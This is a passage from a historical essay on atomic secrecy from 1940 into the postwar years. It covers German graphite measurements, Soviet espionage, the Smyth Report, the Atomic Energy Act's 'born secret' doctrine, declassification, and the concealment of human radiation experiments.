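in which *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section. A shorter diffusion length means more absorption. With 4 barns for σₛ, a value then in common use, Bothe got 9.2 millibarns. With the modern value the same data give about 7.7.

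To find out whether carbon or some impurity was responsible, Bothe burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself and concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly work without enriched uranium. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8. Bothe's test was flawed because much of the boron had escaped as vapour during the burning. He had assumed that anything that survived the graphite furnace at 2,400°C would survive burning at 700°C, and researchers worked out why this was wrong only in the 1950s.

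| Material | Wartime absorption value (millibarns) | Value recalculated by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| American graphite probably tested by Fermi in 1940 | 6.4 (measured 1942) | 5.2 |
| Speer graphite from Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Graphite made for the first reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940); 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

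### Did silence cost Germany a reactor?

Weart defends the secrecy by arguing that Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to correct their mistake about graphite. A comparison with Britain supports him. Ord says that British scientists also measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, until the Americans told them of the mistake. The Germans received no such correction. Park and colleagues quote the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the measurement "may have diverted the German bomb program".

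If Bothe had read Fermi's figure, he would have had good reason to look again for impurities. But other German scientists found them without it. Georg Joos had warned the army in March 1940 that boron was the most dangerous impurity in carbon. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in Bothe's graphite and suggested that some of it had disappeared when the graphite was burned. His later measurements put the boron at roughly seven atoms per million. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly. Secrecy within the German programme may have been the reason, since the army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them.

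The army did learn of it, and acknowledged in its review of February 1942 that the graphite had contained boron and that carbon's true absorption was probably lower. It still rejected graphite, because its experts thought carbon could not practically be made any purer. By then the Germans knew the main thing they could have learned from Fermi's paper, and it did not change their decision.

Park and colleagues think the decision was sensible. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, and Siemens had lost its American supply in January 1940. It increasingly depended on coke made from coal, while German steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. Even American graphite was barely good enough. In January 1941 Fermi also burned a sample and found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped, but the physicist at National Carbon who had measured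 the boron for him dismissed the idea for much the same reasons as Bothe. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* calls the two laboratories' tests "identically pessimistic", which overstates the similarity, since Columbia kept asking for purer graphite.

The Americans solved the problem with better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which used an unusually pure local petroleum coke. In May 1942 a test of graphite made from this coke gave a *k* of 0.995, just short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave graphite its highest production priority, and on 2 December Fermi's reactor in Chicago started up. Publishing the 1940 figure would not have given the Germans that coke. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's calculated how large a reactor built with the Siemens graphite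 would have needed to be, and Park and colleagues consider that size impractical.

A letter from 1947 points the other way. In it, a former Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German programme, that the company could have supplied purer graphite at any time if asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true, and blamed the authorities for taking too little interest. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager meant heating the graphite more strongly, which drives off metals but leaves the boron. Heisenberg also had a reason to blame others, and spent years attributing the failure to Bothe. Still, nobody in Germany seems to have pressed the manufacturer as Szilard pressed his suppliers, and an encouraging result from Columbia might have prompted someone to do so.

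Heavy water was also a reasonable choice on cost. Ord estimates that a heavy-water reactor needs one or two tonnes of uranium and a graphite reactor about fifty. The German army controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water and believed it could produce much more in Germany at an acceptable price. It did not foresee that the Allies would repeatedly sabotage the Norwegian plant. The Germans also lost time by arranging their uranium in layers. When they finally tried a more efficient lattice in February 1945, they came very close to a working reactor, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

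By then the programme had long since lost priority. After the setbacks of December 1941, the German army decided that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future, and it handed the work to a civilian ministry. The American programme spent $1.83 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. A graphite reactor would have given Germany a way to make plutonium, but Germany would still have needed factories to extract the metal and a bomb design that the Americans found exceptionally difficult.

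### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, who were refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of pure uranium-235. The true figure was more than ten times as much, but physicists had been thinking of tons of ordinary uranium, and a factory might conceivably produce kilograms of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls sent the British government a six-page memorandum and published nothing. The Germans may never have discovered how little uranium-235 a bomb needed.

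The memorandum proposed a bomb that used fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord says the evidence suggests that the German programme never considered a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235. A published paper by two well-known physicists would have given it that idea and an estimate that made the project look affordable. Germany might still have lacked the means for uranium separation, which took the largest share of the American budget.

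This silence also kept the idea from allies. American scientists did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, was responsible for part of the delay. He received a British report on the bomb in 1941 and filed it without showing it to his scientists, and a British-based physicist had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) credits the memorandum with allowing British scientists to deal with the Americans as equals, but this depended on the right Americans reading the results.

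The censorship of 1940 therefore succeeded as an agreement, but its effect on the German bomb programme is unproven and, for graphite, was probably small. At the time, the physicists had reports that Berlin had set aside a large institute for uranium research, and they could not have known that Germany would run short of coke or that its army would lose interest. Given what they knew, delaying publication by a few years was a small sacrifice to deny Germany any help.

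## Soviet espionage and whom atomic secrecy kept out

American physicists had stopped publishing on fission to keep their results from Germany, but their silence led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to infer that the Americans had a secret bomb project. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, without a neutron striking them. They reported this to the *Physical Review*, and no American responded. Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found nothing on fission. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own research programme.

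Flerov was right, but his letter may not have changed anything. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, because Moscow also had intelligence reports. Holloway describes these reports in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*. In October 1941 the Soviet embassy in London forwarded the report of the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up to check Frisch and Peierls's calculation. The report concluded that a bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was close to Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin ordered a research project only on 28 September 1942,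 after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb.

Soviet physicists had also learned much from journals before the Americans stopped publishing on fission. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar to propose military work on atomic energy. His letter, which the Wilson Center has published, cited recent papers, most of them foreign. At about the same time, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. According to Holloway, they relied on the paper on critical mass that Peierls had hesitated to publish in 1939. That paper probably helped them more than the missing papers Flerov noticed, because it gave them a method, while the missing papers showed only that others were interested.

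### What the spies passed on

Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, first saw the British documents in late 1942. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In mid-1943 he stressed the great value of 237 further documents on plutonium and enriched uranium. Even with this knowledge, he was short of people and equipment. A progress report of February 1943, also published by the Wilson Center, shows that he had a laboratory, but the equipment for separating uranium-235 existed only as a draft. In September 1944, in a letter translated by the Wilson Center, he told Beria that work abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science, while the situation at home remained "completely unsatisfactory".

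Much of the Soviet spies' best material came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and Communist, began spying while working on the bomb in Britain and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. That same year, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the laboratory, offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of these cases, reports that spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

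| Spy | Position | What he gave the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | British official | Almost certainly the MAUD report, 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain and at Los Alamos | Data on plutonium and uranium separation; a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, 1945; early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, 1948 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A second account of the plutonium bomb; methods of uranium separation |
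| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | A physical sample of one bomb component |
| Alan Nunn May | Physicist in Canada | Data on a Canadian reactor; 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |

The list may be incomplete. A Los Alamos laboratory article, *Oscar Seborer*, discusses a fourth spy there, whom historians identified only decades later.

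General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had security officers read letters and listen to telephone calls, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they "caught not one spy at Los Alamos". Codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from intercepted Soviet cables, and he confessed the next year. The cables also exposed Hall, but he never faced charges because he refused to confess and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables.

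The project also needed scientists whom its security officers distrusted. In February 1942 the US Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Vannevar Bush overruled the Navy. Bush thought it safer to bring such people in, swear them to secrecy and watch them than to leave them free to talk. This approach made sense for Compton, who might have been indiscreet, but it could not stop someone like Fuchs, who joined the work and lied.

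### How closely the Soviet bomb followed the American one

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Khariton, who led the design, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, which would have been more expensive. Khariton's team still checked everything, since it could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Hall's account helped the team rule out American disinformation, which mattered because its members had reason to fear execution if the test failed.

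Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for scientific intuition. His colleagues learned how much had come from spies only when the archives began to open around 1990. But a Russian intelligence official quoted by The Moscow Times said that Soviet scientists could not have understood the stolen material unless they had been close to the answers themselves. Intelligence officers had good reason to exaggerate their own contribution, which makes the official's concession somewhat more credible.

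### How much time did espionage save?

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that espionage saved it two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the stolen data may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists had to check and adapt it so laboriously, although it "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein also considers the saving hard to quantify. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* favors Holloway's view because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but notes that his figure seems to be a subjective guess.

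How much time espionage saved depends partly on what was holding the Soviet project back. A bomb needs a working design and enough plutonium or uranium-235, so nobody can test one until both are ready. Suppose the plutonium would have been ready in the summer of 1949 with or without spies. The stolen design then saved two years if Soviet physicists would have needed until 1951 to design the bomb themselves, but no time if they could have designed it by that summer.

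Materials were a serious problem. According to Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, a wartime plan for uranium mining relied on students working in their holidays, and on donkeys and camels to carry the ore along mountain paths. In August 1945 the Soviet government still did not know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on his first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but even with the American design he was two years late.

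But the shortage also made the stolen design more useful. A uranium bomb is simpler than a plutonium bomb, and Holloway says the Soviet Union would have tested one first if it had the material. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without the stolen design, Soviet physicists would have had to wait until then unless they worked out a plutonium bomb themselves, which fits Holloway's estimate quite well.

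The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, in which secrecy without useful leaks did not hold back a capable and well-funded rival for long. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for it, but they turned out to be misleading, and Peierls notes that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a bomb similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the United States. Even with the help of excellent spies, it had needed four years to catch up on the fission bomb. The spies may well have saved time on that first bomb, though, because in 1945 the Soviet Union lacked the factories and experienced designers it had by the 1950s.

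The Soviets also had help from a public source. In August 1945 the American government published Smyth's history of the project, partly to make clear what former employees could discuss. Groves thought the book was safe because it left out the most technical secrets. Gordin says that it gave the Soviets a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers, few of whom could have seen the stolen documents. He concludes that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong".

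Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb might have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans from intervening. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that without the spies the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is speculative, since Stalin also had other reasons for agreeing.

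### Workers, Congress and the British

Secrecy worked better against people who were not trying to steal anything. Every worker on the Manhattan Project signed a secrecy pledge. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, the Oak Ridge chemist recalls that staff could refer to uranium only by its codename, Tuballoy, under threat of prison. Information still escaped. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history. In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed security officers by asking to tour the uranium plant. They said they had deduced what the Americans were making, as any technical person might.

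The project's leaders had reason to keep Congress out. Wellerstein explains that Congress could have cut the project's funding or forced a public debate, whereas the Germans probably could not have stopped it even if they had known about it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel complained to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he knew only rumours, including one that a barrel of the new material could destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumours in public. Stimson told him nothing, and Engel eventually backed down. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Secrecy probably did save time, but it also meant that hardly any elected official could question what the money was for.

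After the war, American secrecy excluded Britain, which had helped to start the project. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the Americans had needed British consent to publish Smyth's history. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of this cooperation, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The Act does not explain the whole delay, because Britain was also short of money and many of its scientists had already seen the work at Los Alamos. One of those scientists, Fuchs, gave Moscow the American ideas for a hydrogen bomb two years after the Act passed.

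### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, allowed his scientists somewhat more discussion, but staff at Oak Ridge knew very little. Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* how this nearly caused an accident. Los Alamos sent his colleague Emilio Segrè to inspect the Oak Ridge plant, where he saw workers wheeling around containers of uranium dissolved in water.

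The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. They did not know that far less uranium can sustain a chain reaction when dissolved in water than when dry, because water slows neutrons down. The radiation from such a reaction could kill people nearby, though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

Feynman then visited the plant and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* quotes his explanation that Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but missed another on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stocks that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Someone who knew about only one room could not have discovered this, however carefully they followed the limit for that room.

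The army did not want Feynman to explain any of this to the staff. On Oppenheimer's advice, he replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. Chemjobber (2013), a chemistry blog, quotes his argument that people cannot "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". The officers gave in. Feynman told the story decades later and may have embellished it, but the physics is sound. Scientists in every major country had known since 1939 that slow neutrons split uranium, so keeping this from the workers mainly hid the plant's purpose from them and denied Germany nothing.

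### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Secrecy also limited who could discuss how to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent a report to the Secretary of War. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city and predicted that peacetime secrecy would be futile. The project classified their report as Secret, so they could not put these arguments to Congress or the public.

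Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked for its release in January 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the original with the version printed that May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. Some of the changes may have had a security purpose. Officials reduced "a million times more destructive" to a thousand, probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb, and removed references to thorium, a metal whose supply Groves was secretly trying to control. But they also deleted a sentence saying that how the United States first revealed the bomb might be of "fateful importance". They inked over another line so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. As far as he can make out, it warned that early, unannounced use might lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent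 Germany".

Szilard and Teller were the two physicists who argued hardest in 1939 for keeping fission research secret, but by 1945 they had no say in when the secrecy would end. That July, Szilard circulated a petition to President Truman against the use of the bomb. Secrecy rules allowed him to ask only people already on the project to sign it. Teller refused, replying that the one cause he felt entitled to pursue was "the necessity of lifting the secrecy" on the broad issues of their work. The petition apparently did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. The government kept it classified until 1961, although it argued about policy and contained no technical secrets.

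### Did secrecy fail against its enemy?

During the war the enemy was Germany and the Soviet Union was an ally, so Soviet espionage does not show that atomic secrecy failed against the enemy and kept information only from people on its own side. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of what it knew, because German officials might have received information and not believed it or passed it on. Better evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held captured German physicists and secretly recorded them. When Heisenberg heard the news of Hiroshima there, he did not at first believe that the Americans had an atomic bomb, so he evidently had no idea how far they had got.

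*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises Wellerstein's judgement that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the Axis powers, Congress and the public, but not from its Soviet ally. Groves told Congress after the war that his security system had been designed mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal people. He had an obvious motive to say so once the spies had been discovered, but the claim fits what his officers did.

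Whether secrecy failed against the Soviet Union after 1945 depends on what it was supposed to achieve. Wellerstein says that scientists who opposed it usually assumed it was meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, which was impossible because other countries could study the same physics. Groves and other well-informed generals wanted to make a bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build. By that standard secrecy had some success, since the Soviets had to work out most of the industrial processes themselves. But that success does not justify withholding information from Congress and the plant's workers, because the most damaging spies were physicists who needed access to do their jobs.

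At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin had known about the project for years, and his spies had predicted the date of the first test to within a week. Truman, as a senator, had tried without success to investigate the project's spending. Holloway doubts that greater openness would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb, but thinks the bomb might have damaged relations between the two countries less if Truman had told Stalin plainly "what he already knew".

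## Atomic classification in the United States after 1945

Breit's committee and the government's Office of Censorship both relied on voluntary cooperation. From 1943, the Office asked newspapers and magazines not to mention "atom smashing" or atomic energy, as Wellerstein explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012). In the year after the war, officials, scientists and Congress had to decide how much of the wartime secrecy to keep. In August 1946, the United States adopted a law that could punish disclosing atomic information with death.

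### The Smyth Report

The government's first step was to publish Smyth's history of the project, which the War Department released on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Bush and his colleague, the chemist James Conant, had proposed it in a letter to the Secretary of War in September 1944. The letter, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, asked for a history containing "all the essential scientific facts". Smyth wrote in the preface, reprinted in *Smyth Report* (1945), that citizens are responsible for national policy and need information to decide it wisely. He did not expect most of them to follow the physics, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to them.

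Groves wanted the Smyth Report published because he thought it would protect the remaining secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that Groves feared they would give everything away little by little without a clear boundary. They could now discuss whatever was in the book and had to assume that everything else was secret. Groves's foreword threatened penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained more. In 1962, Smyth wrote in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that he found it interesting that the people who wanted to release the most and those who wanted to release the least had both supported him.

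The rules that Groves, Smyth and Tolman drew up in the spring of 1945 allowed the Smyth Report to include facts that were already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in making bombs. The report therefore covered the basic physics and the administrative history but barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. On bomb design, it described only the "obvious method" of firing one piece of material into another. Smyth later gave two examples of facts he had left out, which would have been very useful to another country's engineers but which voters did not need. One was the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge. The other was that xenon forms inside a running reactor and absorbs so many neutrons that it nearly prevented the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, from working.

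These rules also distorted the book's account of the bomb. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose dissertation Wellerstein discusses, argues that the book made the bomb look like the work of physicists because basic physics was safer to release than chemistry or engineering, and because Smyth was a physicist himself. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the result "brilliantly misleading". That phrase suggests more intent than there probably was, since the security rules and Smyth's interests would have produced much the same book without any plan to mislead.

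### A textbook from open sources

In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to discover how the bomb worked. They had spent the war on radar and had never had access to the bomb project's secrets. Led by the physicist William Stephens, they gave one another seminars on subjects none of them was expert in, using the Smyth Report and papers published before the war. By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a textbook, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. In the introduction, the head of their department claimed that any physicist in the world could have learned as much from the same sources.

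Chapter 11 explained how to calculate a critical mass and how to bring the material together fast enough for an explosion. It suggested compressing a core by "a spherically symmetrical implosion". Neutrons in a denser core are more likely to hit a nucleus before they escape, so a mass too small to explode at normal density can explode when compressed. The Nagasaki bomb used this principle, which the government still classified, and people in the atomic programme avoided even the word "implosion".

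Two reviewers for the publisher, McGraw-Hill, warned that parts of the book were probably secret. The authors denounced censorship at a press conference, but then sent the manuscript to the War Department, expecting it to confirm that they had broken no rules. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, and his colleague John Manley saw no good way to respond. Chapter 11 clearly contained classified information, but telling the authors which passage to delete would confirm that it was correct. Bradbury urged the department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work, to avoid what Bostrom later called an attention hazard.

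Groves insisted on removing the section on bomb design. In July 1946 an official went to Philadelphia and accused the physicists of seeing secret reports, because they knew the word "implosion" and the rate at which the project produced plutonium. Stephens replied that the word was in Webster's dictionary and that the rate came from a remark by Bohr in the *New York Times*. The physicists still agreed to drop the section if Groves would write a letter clearing them of suspicion. He declined, saying he had not accused them of anything.

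The dispute resumed in 1947, when the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army, apparently without knowing about the agreement. William Parsons, the naval officer who had been in charge of the bomb on the Hiroshima flight, suspected that the authors had tried out their guesses on former Los Alamos physicists, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein gives no sign that Parsons had proof. But if he was right, the book was a poor test of what outsiders could work out, because the physicists' reactions could have shown which guesses were correct. The Commission also wanted to recover 30 or 40 copies of the draft, and an FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory who had them.

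The book appeared in late 1948, without the section on bomb design. By then it was out of date, and hardly anyone noticed it. One of the graduate students who had worked on it had to defend his involvement at a hearing on his security clearance. The Soviet Union gained nothing new from the original draft, because Fuchs had described the implosion bomb to Moscow in 1945. Groves could not have known that, and he may also have had other countries in mind. The government declassified implosion only in 1951, to use the idea as evidence in the espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

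### How Congress created Restricted Data

The negotiations with the War Department took place while Congress was still writing the law. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a study by the Department of Energy's chief historian, Richard Hewlett, traces how the bill changed. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945 with a section called "Dissemination of Information". The section promised the free exchange of basic science and let the government restrict only related technical information, within the limits of the Espionage Act.

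Early in 1946, news broke that Soviet spies had targeted atomic work in Canada and the United States. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act had gaps. It did not clearly stop a former employee from passing on secrets in conversation unless prosecutors could show subversive intent, and it did not cover discoveries by private citizens. By April the committee had renamed the section "Control of Information" and given up trying to separate basic science from technique. The committee created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Only information the new Commission had decided to release was exempt.

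Some members of the House thought even this was too weak. They called the bill a plot to give the secret to the Soviet Union, and some wanted to return the whole project to the army for five years. One attempt to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

### Born secret

Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders and begins when an official decides that a particular document or fact needs protection. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information is secret because of its subject, from the moment someone writes it down or perhaps even thinks of it, until an official releases it. In 1967 a committee of the New York City Bar Association called atomic data "born secret" and all other defence information "born free".

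The doctrine grew out of the Manhattan Project, which had kept everything secret, including its own existence, so the Act changed little for government scientists. It was much less clear whether "all data" included the work of people who had never had ties to the government. If it did, a chemist who found a better way to enrich uranium in a private laboratory would possess a state secret and might commit a crime by publishing it.

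In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant to include private work. He admitted this was open to doubt and suggested that Congress add words to settle it, but it never did. For years the question hardly mattered, because the companies doing such research had contracts with the Commission and had accepted its rules.

Whether the government could restrict privately developed atomic information became an urgent question in 1960, when American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, machines that separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The Atomic Energy Commission worried that centrifuges might make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. It first extended its security rules to companies that had never asked to see its secrets, and later drafted a regulation for "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice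 Department, doubted that Congress had intended to give the Commission so much power, because a law would normally state such a drastic step explicitly. His department accepted the draft after the Commission removed its references to criminal penalties. The bar association's committee called the regulation an unconstitutional restriction on free speech. The government's claim to control such information did not face a serious test in court until 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

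### The argument over control

Supporters of the Act argued that the bomb was too dangerous for ordinary rules. Truman told Congress in October 1945 that it involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". Many people outside the project imagined that there was a single secret the government could keep. Groves hoped only to delay potential enemies, and his office said they should have to work out the idea of implosion for themselves instead of reading it in American publications.

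The scientists who founded the Federation of American Scientists replied that there was "no secret to be kept". They expected secrecy to delay Soviet physicists slightly at best, and to hurt American research through the loss of open discussion. Fermi, who had twice reluctantly agreed to keep results secret, warned that the United States would "lose its superiority in scientific pursuit" unless research was free.

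The Senate committee that drafted the controls agreed with much of this. It wrote in its report that the secrets were "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover", and that the protection they gave was growing weaker every day. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether the secrets would last than about the value of a temporary delay. That value depended on how long the delay would last and how much it would harm American science, and in 1946 nobody could estimate either with much confidence.

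Fermi's warning was too pessimistic about weapons, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did, but it was more accurate about nuclear power. By 1953 companies that wanted to build reactors were pressing for access to classified information, and President Eisenhower told Congress that the restrictions were hindering peaceful uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules, but left the definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged.

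The scientists also argued that people cannot make sensible decisions about something they know nothing about. Smyth thought the public debate over civilian or military control of atomic energy could hardly have taken place without the information in his report. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but the Manhattan Project's history supports his view, since Congress had paid for the bomb without knowing what it was.

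### Declassification

Because everything from the project was secret to begin with, its scientists could publish their wartime work only if someone released it. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to propose a method. Tolman's committee, whose members included Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Urey, went through a list of the project's activities and put each subject into one of three categories, as the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* describes:

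- information to release at once;
- information whose release would help the country's welfare and its security in the long term;
- information to keep secret.

Manley, who became the senior reviewer for weapons, quoted the committee's doubt that concealing science could "in any long term contribute to the national security". By "long term", the committee meant years rather than decades.

Under the resulting system, a laboratory director chose documents and sent them to a reviewer who specialised in the subject. The reviewer compared them with a written guide and made a recommendation to the declassification office. This improved on Breit's committee, which had judged papers without published criteria, because two reviewers using the same guide were more likely to agree. However, the guides were themselves sensitive, because anyone who read them could learn which information was important.

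The system was also slow. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 of the hundreds of thousands of documents the project had produced. They had spent much of that first year writing the guides, but the Commission needed more than another year to release any substantial amount. In August 1948 it opened most physical and biological research, except work on fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90, which include uranium (92) and plutonium (94).

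Some material stayed secret because nobody had a reason to release it. Between 1944 and 1946, the project filed 25 patent applications in sealed packages, which officials inspected in 1950 and then resealed. The Department of Energy reviewed the applications in 1979 and classified all 25. It then abandoned them because the law no longer allowed patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

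### Secrecy about radiation experiments

During the 1940s, doctors working for the atomic programme injected people with plutonium to learn how the body handled it. On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a memo on what to do with reports of such work. In a passage printed in the Deseret News article *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), he asked officials to release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret.

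Officials acted on this reasoning, although the Commission said publicly that only national security justified secrecy. The notes to the *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential committee of the 1990s, show that the Commission's public relations and insurance staff were checking medical reports before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch worried that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees". When Robert Stone, a doctor in San Francisco, asked to publish his research, the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, refused. According to the Spokesman-Review, Wilson explained that the Commission's medical board wanted all reports on human experiments kept classified unless the experimenters had been their own subjects.

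The secrecy also hid the standards that might have protected patients. In 1947 the medical board secretly made informed consent one of the conditions for releasing reports of past experiments. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that officials then apparently used this condition to keep secret some experiments that doctors had done without consent. Safety procedures for plutonium workers relied on data from the main report on the plutonium injections, but the report became available to the public only in 1971, so outside doctors could not check the data for more than twenty years.

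The committee acknowledged that officials may have believed that bad publicity for the atomic programme would itself endanger national security. It also found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects, and that some experiments had appeared openly in medical journals. But the 1947 memo shows how easily a system that starts from secrecy can protect officials. The wartime experiments were already secret, so officials didn't have to invent a security reason for classifying them and only had to decline to release them. Witnesses told the committee that the government had kept these secrets from the American public, not from an enemy, and the committee concluded that such secrecy had left a lasting distrust of official statements about radiation.

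### The Moynihan Commission

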